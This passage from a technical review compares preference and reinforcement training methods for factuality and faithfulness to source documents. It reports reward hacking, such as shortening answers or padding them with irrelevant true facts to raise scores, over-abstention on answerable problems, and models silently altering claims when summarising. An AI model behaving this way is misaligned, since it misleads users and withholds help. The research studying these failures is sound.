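To tell them apart, they counted shifted tokens. The trained model writes an answer, and at each position the untrained model gets the same preceding text and ranks every possible next token. A token counts as shifted if the untrained model ranks it lower than the trained model does. For example, if the trained model continues "Robert Duvall was born in" with its first choice, "San", and "San" is the untrained model's fourth choice, the token has shifted by three places.

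In Llama-2, shifted tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in answers to the open-ended requests. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the problem was under-alignment.

That conclusion fits the open-ended requests, where scores hardly moved. But the analysis didn't cover Llama-3 or the two kinds of question where accuracy fell. Llama-3 lost 27 points on questions with false premises under DPO. Training that barely changed the model's behaviour couldn't have caused that drop, so the losses still need another explanation.

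### Pairs about single facts

Mask-DPO handles biographies that mix true and false statements by training on selected sentences. Yuan and colleagues instead added preference pairs that each concern one fact. They split the training biographies into single-fact statements and asked the model many times whether each statement was true. They kept only the statements that the model sometimes judged true and sometimes false, using the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the incorrect one as the rejected answer. This produced 2,063 extra pairs for each model.

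The reported average gain of 3.45% roughly matches the average improvement over the models before any training, which was about 5.8 points for Llama-2 and 1.0 for Llama-3. Compared with training on biography pairs alone, adding the single-fact pairs gained about 1.4 points for Llama-2 and 6.8 for Llama-3. For Llama-3, then, the single-fact pairs mostly reversed the loss that the biography pairs had caused.

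The repair was also uneven. Llama-3's open-ended answers lost most of what they had gained, and nearly all the improvement came from short questions and questions with false premises. With KTO, accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 65.9% to 96.8%. Judging whether a statement is true is close to the skill this test requires, so some of the gain may come from practice at a similar task. A model that had only become more likely to object would also do well on a set of questions with false premises.

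The choice of facts mattered. When Yuan and colleagues used trivia questions about the same people instead, Llama-3 averaged 72.9% after DPO, hardly better than without the extra pairs.

### Online training and new domains

All five algorithms learn from a fixed set of pairs. Online reinforcement learning instead uses answers generated during training, and its most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's "advantage".

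If four biographies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, but limits how much one step can gain from changing any token's probability. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, and many penalise drift from a frozen reference model. If every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

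Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared how GRPO and DPO perform when the subject and style change. They used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. The DPO model won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news, a drop of 31.8 points. The GRPO model won 62.6% and 58.8%, a drop of 3.8 points.

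Karouzos and colleagues read this as DPO over-specialising. But the DPO and GRPO models did about equally well on news, so GRPO's gap was smaller because it did worse on Reddit. With OLMo-3-7B, another open model, DPO had the smaller gap, at 1.0 points compared with 8.3 for GRPO. And these win rates measure which summary the judge preferred, which isn't the same as accuracy.

Training on examples from the new domain helped more than changing the algorithm. When a stronger model wrote the preferred summaries of news articles, the DPO model's win rate on news rose to 78.5%, or to 77.1% with a tenth of that data. But the summaries also became more repetitive. About 10% followed the stronger model's template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones.

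### Short answers and irrelevant facts

In online training, a model can learn to give answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found several examples when they trained a model at Meta to reason before giving long factual answers. One was the familiar loophole that a model can raise its factual precision score by writing less.

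Rewarding the number of correct facts led to a different shortcut, which was to add correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model would answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

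Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a reward with three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported by web search results. The first term is roughly precision. The second rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. "Win" is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

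Of three possible answers about Wildes, the only one that wins its comparison is a detailed biography with a few errors. Of the other two, one says only that he is an immigration attorney, and the other is mostly about immigration law.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | F ÷ T | F ÷ (T + 1) | Adding detail (λ = 0.01) | Adding relevance (μ = 0.1) | All three (λ = μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
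| One fact | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Biography | 36 / 40 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Immigration law | 38 / 40 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.29 |

Plain precision ranks the one-fact answer first. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this moves that answer to last place. The detail term doesn't separate the biography from the digression on immigration law. The relevance term puts the biography first, but only because the two are close in precision. Its bonus of 0.1 wouldn't be enough if the biography's precision were 20 points lower than the digression's.

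### Six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 synthetic questions, then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000. They ran VeriScore's steps in parallel on 32 high-end GPUs, which cut the time to score an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They tested the model on LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography and the hard sections of Factory and FactBench. These benchmarks range from biographies to questions that real users asked a chatbot.

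The figures below are averages over the six. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared answers with the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
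| GRPO, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model, which raised precision by 23.1 points and made 23% more supported claims, was rewarded only for precision and relevance, with the detail term turned off (λ = 0). Even rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in this experiment, perhaps because the reward's denominator already penalises very short ones. But GPT-4o rated those answers worse, and worse still when the detail term was added, because that term encouraged true statements that had little to do with the question.

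DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, while the main model's reward included relevance, so the precision-only GRPO run is a fairer comparison between DPO and online training. That run beat DPO by about 2 points on precision and 6 on win rate. Most of the main model's advantage in usefulness therefore came from the relevance term.

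Chen and colleagues did not have people check these scores. They used different language models for the training reward and the final evaluation, but both followed VeriScore's procedure of extracting claims and searching the web, so a model could still learn to exploit errors the two share.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried a variant of this reward on two other models, replacing precision with a test that an answer fails if any sentence is unsupported. They also gave each question a checklist of points a good answer should cover. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of answers passing the test rose from 20.6% to 49.6%, but the average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.9 and the checklist score from 0.36 to 0.22. The detail and relevance terms were too weak to offset such a strict test.

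They got a better balance by adding the checklist score to the reward, so that an answer with one unsupported sentence could still earn credit for its content. With that reward, 38.2% of answers passed and the checklist score rose to 0.46. They also tested Qwen3-4B on creative writing. Its win rate was 20.8% before the training, 10.8% after training with a reward only for passing the strict test, and 29.2% after training with the combined reward.

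(When the prompt includes source documents, a model can also raise its score by copying sentences from them, a shortcut that *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines.)

### KLCF: checking the facts before training starts

Searching the web for every claim makes online training expensive. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method from Baidu that does the searching in advance. For each training question, the original model writes eight answers. Another model extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and the important supported claims become a checklist of facts that the original model can state. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small "truthfulness" model to score claims without looking anything up.

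The main reward during training has three parts. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the new answer states correctly. Precision is the same share, leaving out the facts that the answer omits. Truthfulness is the average score that the small model gives to the answer's claims, including those not on the checklist. An answer that matches six of ten checklist facts, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.86. Li and colleagues gave half the weight to truthfulness and a quarter each to recall and precision, and added small terms for format, length and general quality.

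Scoring an answer this way took 2.0 seconds when run in parallel, compared with 10.6 for FActScore, and used no searches. Preparing the checklists and the small model took about 20 hours.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from its pretrained version. LongWiki is a set of questions built from Wikipedia pages. The win rate is measured against the pretrained model's answers on LongFact.

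| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| KLCF (both) | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone gave the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half. Adding the checklist restored the content but lost much of that precision. The win rates of about 95% look less impressive because the opponent was a pretrained model, which is poor at answering questions. When Li and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version instead, LongFact recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision only from 78.8% to 80.8%, so training mainly led the model to state more of the facts it had already learned.

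Li and colleagues also ran DPO and GRPO with the same reward signals, which separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward better than Chen and colleagues' comparison does. They started from an SFT version of the 14-billion-parameter model. With FActScore as the reward, the win rate on LongFact was 29.6% for GRPO and 47.2% for DPO. With KLCF's rewards, it was 79.3% for GRPO and 56.9% for DPO. GRPO, the online method, did better than DPO with KLCF's rewards and worse with FActScore, which makes sense if online training is more effective at increasing whatever the reward measures, even when the reward is a bad one.

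KLCF can't teach new facts because the checklist contains only claims the original model made. It also depends on Wikipedia to remove that model's misconceptions before training.

### When "I don't know" should earn a reward

Declining to answer is sometimes best, and whether to reward it depends on how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores b. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so the model should abstain only if p is below b.

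Wang and colleagues used b = 0.1 in the 2025 experiments on Qwen3-4B. With that reward, the model should still guess when it has only a one-in-five chance of being right. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which has much harder questions, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct ones also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Losing a third of the correct answers is probably a good trade there, since over 95% of the model's answers had been wrong.

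Models also learned to abstain quickly. On TriviaQA, the wrong-answer rate of a second model, MiMo-7B, dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and accuracy rose substantially only after that. But abstention depended on the prompt. In a separate test, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model never declined, so they recommend including it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

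A larger reward for abstaining can make a model withhold answers it knows. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. The model got 70.1% of the training problems right when it answered. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering earns about 0.70 on average. When the reward for abstaining, b, is higher than that, a model that treats all problems alike does better by never answering.

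A model that judged each problem separately wouldn't have this difficulty. With b at 0.8, for example, it should still answer any problem it has more than an 80% chance of solving. But when Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for abstaining too high, their model answered at most 20% of new problems, although about 70% of its answers had been right before this training.

Their analysis of GRPO suggests how this happens. An update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on similar problems, so learning to abstain on hard problems makes it abstain more on easy ones. Once every sampled answer to an easy problem is "I don't know", all the advantages are zero, so that group provides no training signal for the model to start answering again.

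*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The case for abstaining is strongest when nobody could answer the question as asked. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline such questions and identify the missing information. They also rewarded it for answering answerable questions correctly. The model became better at abstaining and kept its strong performance on answerable questions. Rewarding it for identifying what is missing also discourages a blanket "I don't know".

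### Factuality in the leading models of 2026

Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing can only help. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests knowledge across many subjects, penalises wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, the benchmark's main index runs from −100 to 100, does not penalise declining to answer, and gives 0 to a model with as many wrong answers as right ones. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

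The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra still guessed about half the time when it lacked the answer.

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

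These models differ from their predecessors in size, data and several stages of training, so we can't attribute the improvements to factuality rewards in particular. Still, GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can guess much less often without answering fewer questions correctly, which the small models in the SimpleQA and mathematics experiments failed to do.

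## Can preference training make a model follow the document it is given?

Preference training can target faithfulness to a document if the chosen answer in each pair is the one that matches the document, even where the document is wrong. A factuality reward instead measures whether the answer is true.

### Context-DPO: the passage against memory

The Komšić passage comes from a training set of this kind. Bi and colleagues began with 30,295 true triples about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and linked some of them into chains. One chain links the footballer Bobby Moore to his country, the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom to its head of state, Charles III. They then made every link false. In the altered version, Moore is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state is Željko Komšić.

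The question is "Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship?" For the passage, GPT-4 wrote true descriptions of Moore and of the United States, about 100 words each, and the names were then swapped.

The chosen answer follows the passage, reasoning that Moore is a citizen of the United States and that its head of state is Željko Komšić, and so answers Željko Komšić. The rejected answer, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", takes the same steps with the true facts and answers Charles III. Templates supply the wording of both, so nobody has to write or label them. Context-DPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to these pairs.

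Swapping names in a passage can produce strange text. In one passage that turns the Indian film *Gully Boy* into an American one, the film is still in Hindi and is "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". The program apparently replaced "in" because it matches India's country code. Real documents that contradict a model's memory are usually more coherent than this, and probably easier for a model to follow.

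### How ConFiQA scores an answer

The resulting benchmark, ConFiQA, has three sets of 6,000 questions. One set asks about single facts. Questions in the other two take two to four steps to answer, and the passage has one false fact in one set and a false fact at every step in the other.

Bi and colleagues report the share of answers that give the passage's answer, which I'll call P here in the formula, and the share that give the true answer from memory, M. The reluctance ratio is

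reluctance = M ÷ (P + M)

Before training, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer to 61.5% of single-fact questions, the remembered answer to 25.6%, and some other answer to the rest. Its reluctance ratio was therefore 25.6 ÷ (61.5 + 25.6), or 29.4%. GPT-4o's ratio was 82.5%, and Bi and colleagues suggest that more advanced models rely more on their own knowledge.

The scoring has a serious flaw, though. A response counts towards P only if it leaves out the true answer, so a model that reported the passage's claim and then corrected it would score as stubborn, despite being both faithful and truthful. The question also isn't worded to be about what the passage says. Charles III is the correct answer to the question as worded, so some of this "stubbornness" reflects a reasonable reading of what the user wants.

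### Large gains on single facts

The table gives P in percent, first for single-fact questions and then for multi-step questions with a false fact at every step. The "Bob said" prompt, which involves no training, presents the passage as something Bob said and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion.

| Model | Before training | "Bob said" prompt | SFT on the chosen answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
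| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 / 38.8 | 77.3 / 50.7 | 63.2 / 39.3 | 92.3 / 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 / 21.7 | 32.7 / 13.0 | 36.9 / 23.5 | 69.7 / 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 14.1 | 60.3 / 26.7 | 39.4 / 13.8 | 78.6 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 10.0 | 58.0 / 31.0 | 24.8 / 11.5 | 74.3 / 54.9 |

Context-DPO had the highest score in every case. The paper's headline improvement of 280% is the average relative gain for Qwen2-7B, which started with a very low score. For Llama-2-7B on the multi-step questions, the gain was about 14 points, and the "Bob said" prompt raised the score by nearly as much.

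The training also carried over to other tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries paired here with altered passages, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 88.9% of the time after training, up from 50.8%. In another test, the prompt included a false fact, such as that Jared Kushner is a Canadian citizen, and asked for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. With one worked example in the prompt, training raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.4%. These are neutral facts, and silent changes to documents on sensitive subjects are a separate problem.

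### Is it the contrast that helps?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same passages and faithful answers barely changed the models. Bi and colleagues conclude that a model learns to follow the passage more reliably by comparing two answers than by imitating one.

A plausible explanation is that DPO focuses training on where the two answers differ. Both answers about Moore begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of". SFT trains the model on every word, including this opening, which it can already predict. In DPO, the opening changes both log-probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels, leaving the choice between "United States" and "United Kingdom" and everything that follows from it. DPO also directly lowers the probability of the remembered answer.

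But SFT did much better in other experiments. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), Si, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on synthetic questions, and its accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2% to 70.3%. Their Context-DPO version scored only slightly higher, at 72.9%. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025), plain SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B from 50.7 to 66.0 on one measure of faithfulness on ConFiQA. Bi and colleagues' SFT changed all four models so little that the training may have been too light.

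The choice of passages may matter as much as the loss. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues that training a model on answers it already knows reinforces answering from memory, because it can produce them without reading the passage. When the passage contradicts its memory, the model can get the training answer only from the passage. Both SFT and DPO can benefit from such passages, so the evidence for contrast is weaker than the table suggests.

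### CANOE: from short answers to long ones

CANOE, the method that Si and colleagues propose, uses short questions with checkable answers to train a model on long answers as well.

The dataset starts with about 30,000 triples from Wikidata, and GPT-4o wrote passages and questions around them. The last entity in the triple or chain of triples is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. The 10,000 training questions come in four types. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, some mix in text about other subjects, and some contain a false fact.

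CANOE trains with a version of GRPO, the online method that compares several sampled answers to one prompt. For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. If the question is where Super Mario originated, these might be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and "Japan". The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

- The short answer exactly matches the key.
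- The model can produce the correct short answer when the long answer replaces the passage in its prompt.
- The output has the required format.

The long-answer score is an indirect check, because a long answer that contains the correct fact and three invented ones can still earn the point. A useless long answer about Super Mario can also earn it if the model already knows the character is Japanese. The false passages prevent the second problem, because answering from memory then produces the wrong answer.

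The results below are for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o for comparison. The top three rows show accuracy in percent. For summaries and long answers, the score is the share of outputs in which a checking model classified every statement as supported by the source.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Context-DPO | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| FaithEval (multiple choice, false passages) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
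| Questions with real search results | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| News summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Long answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| Average of all tests | 57.4 | 56.4 | 59.8 | 73.6 | 65.3 |

CANOE raised scores on every test, while Context-DPO scored lower than the untrained model on FaithEval. The CANOE paper reports a larger average gain, 22.6 points, because it uses exact matching for most short answers. A model can also score higher on that measure by learning to reply with a name instead of a sentence.

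The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on average, but mainly because GPT-4o often did not repeat false facts. GPT-4o was better at summaries, long answers and questions with real search results, tasks closer to what most users need.

When Si and colleagues trained only on short answers with ordinary GRPO, without the long-answer reward, the model began copying fragments of the source instead of writing summaries. GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 out of 100 before training to 23.5, whereas training with CANOE raised it to 79.7.

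ConFiQA scores also depend heavily on the setup. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of single-fact questions, while Si and colleagues found 52.2%. The gains within each paper are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

### The cost of obeying a wrong document

The main objection to this training is that a model trained to follow any passage will repeat a wrong one. A model scores higher on ConFiQA when it does this. Llama-2-7B's score of 92.3% means that it gave false answers to 92.3% of the questions, none of which included an instruction to rely on the passage.

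Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check whether training had harmed the model's factual accuracy, and found changes of at most about two points on the test's main measure. Si and colleagues also found that CANOE preserved factual accuracy. But in both checks the models answered without a passage, so the results show that the models kept their knowledge but not whether they would use it when a document was wrong.

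Incorrect documents can mislead models even without special training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that incorrect documents can override correct knowledge in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, and do so more often when they make up more of the retrieved text.

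Training with supporting text can make a model less accurate. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Including more supporting text in the training prompts improved accuracy when helpful text was available at test time, but generally reduced it when the text was missing or conflicted with the correct answer.

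Following a wrong document is a fault only when the user wants the truth rather than a report of what the document says. A model that handles both kinds of request needs to distinguish them, and it can't learn to do so from preference pairs in which the preferred answer always follows the document.

### Weighing the passage against memory

A model can also be trained to answer correctly whether the passage is right or wrong, rather than to always follow it. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this situated faithfulness and measures it by averaging a model's accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with incorrect ones.

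The CR-DPO method has the model answer a question once from memory and once from the passage, then explain which source it trusts and why. Preference pairs come from questions where only one of the two answers is correct. The model is told which source is right and asked to explain why, and this explanation becomes the chosen reasoning. The model is then told that the other source is right, and its explanation for that becomes the rejected reasoning.

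One test question asks where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years, and the passage says Philadelphia. Before training, Llama-3-8B correctly recalled that Daley ran Chicago from 1955 to 1976 but still answered Philadelphia because the passage was detailed. After training, it rejected the passage and answered Chicago.

The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model got 69.7% right with no passage, and an average over six question sets.

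| Llama-3-8B | Right passage | Wrong passage | Average | Average, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with passage | 96.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| Written comparison, no training | 86.7% | 34.0% | 60.4% | 53.5% |
| Rule: use memory when confident | 83.0% | 64.6% | 73.8% | 58.7% |
| CR-DPO | 85.3% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 62.4% |

CR-DPO raised accuracy from 12.0% to 61.0% when the passage was wrong, but lowered it by 10.7 points when the passage was right. A simple rule that used the remembered answer whenever its probability passed a threshold did slightly better on TriviaQA, but CR-DPO did better across the six datasets. In a version with one pair per question, replacing DPO with SFT lowered the average by 5.5 points, so contrasting preferred and rejected answers helped here.

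Weighting right and wrong passages equally makes this trade-off look better than it might be in practice. On the TriviaQA figures, CR-DPO beats the plain prompt only if more than about 18% of passages are wrong, so it would lower accuracy for a company searching its own well-kept records but might raise it for someone searching an unmoderated forum. Accuracy with right passages fell further on FreshQA, from 91.3% to 70.0%. FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time, and these are the questions for which a model most needs a document.

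### Misleading, correct and irrelevant context

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, try to avoid that drawback. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and workplace policy. Each question comes in four versions: with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text.

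The main measure is the flip rate, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when a misleading hint is added. Qwen3-4B answered 945 questions correctly without context, and a misleading hint changed 331 of those answers to wrong ones, a flip rate of 35.0%. GPT-5.5's rate was 10.5%. Both models' rates depended on the source of the hint. GPT-5.5 never flipped when the hint was a user's mistaken belief, but it flipped 25.5% of the time when the false claim appeared in a retrieved document.

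SCOPE starts with questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong after a misleading one. The correct answer is the chosen response, and the misled answer is the rejected response. Sun and colleagues use this same pair with all four versions of the prompt, in equal proportions, and leave the DPO loss unchanged. They compare SCOPE with methods including DPO on only the misleading prompts and SFT on the chosen answers under all four prompts.

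| Model and training | Accuracy, no context | Misleading | Correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| SFT, all four prompts | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| DPO, misleading prompts only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
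| With a warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| SFT, all four prompts | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
| DPO, misleading prompts only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, DPO on misleading prompts alone cut accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%, because the model had learned to resist hints in general. SCOPE avoided this. It was better than SFT at preserving accuracy with correct hints, but not at resisting misleading ones. A warning in the prompt produced most of the resistance to misleading hints without any training.

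SCOPE trains only on questions the model can already answer alone, and the chosen answer is the same under all four prompts, so a model that ignored all added text could satisfy every preference pair. The trained models didn't ignore it, since correct hints still raised their accuracy, but the training gives them no practice at taking an unfamiliar fact from a document. Resisting a bad hint in a mathematics problem is also easier than rejecting a false claim about an obscure person, because the model can redo the calculation.

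*ReCon* (2026) also looks for a balance between the passage and the model's own knowledge, and includes cases where several passages contradict each other. It compares its method with others that push the model towards only one of the two.

### Preferences that ignore the context

More generally, the standard DPO loss can't show whether the model's preference depends on the context in the prompt, because each preference pair comes with only one prompt. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

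Each training prompt contained an image, a request and a caption with extra detail about the image. The chosen answer described only what was in the image, and the rejected one included objects that weren't. The contextual preference gain is the difference between the DPO margin with the caption and the margin without it. After training with DPO or either of two variants, SimPO and RDPO, the gains clustered around zero. Models with higher gains tended to hallucinate less.

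Their correction, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the loss. If m is the margin with the caption, m′ is the margin without it, and L(z) = −log σ(z), then

loss = L(m) + λc L(m − m′) + λu L(m′)

The middle term rewards a stronger preference for the correct answer with the caption than without it. The last term discourages the model from widening this gap by weakening its preference when the caption is absent.

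Suppose m is 0.6 and m′ is 0.5. With the constants used for the smaller model, λc = 0.5 and λu = 0.3, the loss is 0.437 + 0.322 + 0.142, or about 0.90. If m rises to 0.9 and m′ stays the same, the loss falls to about 0.74.

On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, hallucinated objects in 16.1% of its responses before training. The rate was 6.0% after DPO without captions, 2.5% after DPO with captions in the training prompts, and 1.6% after C²-DPO. The 36% reduction in the paper's abstract is the last drop, from 2.5% to 1.6%, but most of the improvement came earlier. Captions clearly helped, even though the resulting preferences hardly depended on them.

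A gain near zero isn't always a fault, because the image stays in the prompt when the caption is removed and may already show everything the caption describes. Ko and colleagues' text-only experiment measured general instruction-following and involved no documents, so it doesn't show how much the problem affects methods such as Context-DPO. Si and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since Context-DPO left Llama-3-8B's accuracy almost unchanged (59.5% compared with 59.3%) on a version of ConFiQA with true passages. The model therefore hadn't simply learned to prefer false answers.

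### When the passage has no answer

Every ConFiQA passage contains an answer, so training on ConFiQA can't teach a model what to do when the answer is missing. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on pairs of passages for the same question, one with the necessary evidence and one without it. A faithful model should answer when the evidence is present and decline when it is missing.

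Most models answered too readily. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48.7% of the time when the evidence was missing and declined only 8.7% of the time when it was present. Written reasoning increased unsupported answers in 10 of 12 Qwen models, including from 27.9% to 56.6% for Qwen3.6-27B.

False passages produced a different error. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often declined to answer instead of repeating the passage or answering from memory. It declined 45.8% of questions when the passage contained a false answer, compared with 13.9% when it contained the true one.

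Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train models on different mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. Models trained on more answerable questions gave more unsupported answers, and those trained on more unanswerable ones declined even when the evidence was there. When the two kinds of question came from different datasets, the models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

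## When does alignment training make a model less faithful to its source?

Context-DPO trains models to repeat neutral false claims, such as one that names the wrong president. Real documents also contain dangerous or offensive claims. Alignment training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm, makes models less likely to repeat these. A model asked to summarise such a document may change the claim without flagging the change. Zahraei and colleagues call this alignment-induced unfaithfulness and traced it through several stages of training.

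### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

Each test document is an announcement, about 264 words long, of the result of a large study by several institutions. Zahraei and colleagues wrote templates and inserted one of two claims into each. For example, the study finds in one version that infants should sleep on their backs, and in the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The first is the "confirming" version, because it agrees with what models have learned, and the second is the "opposing" one.

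There are 940 pairs. Of these, 386 concern safety topics (health misinformation, false science and stereotypes), 248 concern mathematics and neutral facts, and 306 concern contested questions such as immigration policy. Zahraei and colleagues asked 22 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, to summarise every document in one sentence. Their main measure is

gap = % of confirming documents reported faithfully − % of opposing documents reported faithfully

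After DPO, the open model Tulu-3 70B scored 96.7% and 65.5%, a gap of 31.2 points. A model that reported every document as written would have a gap of zero, and so would one that misreported both kinds equally often.

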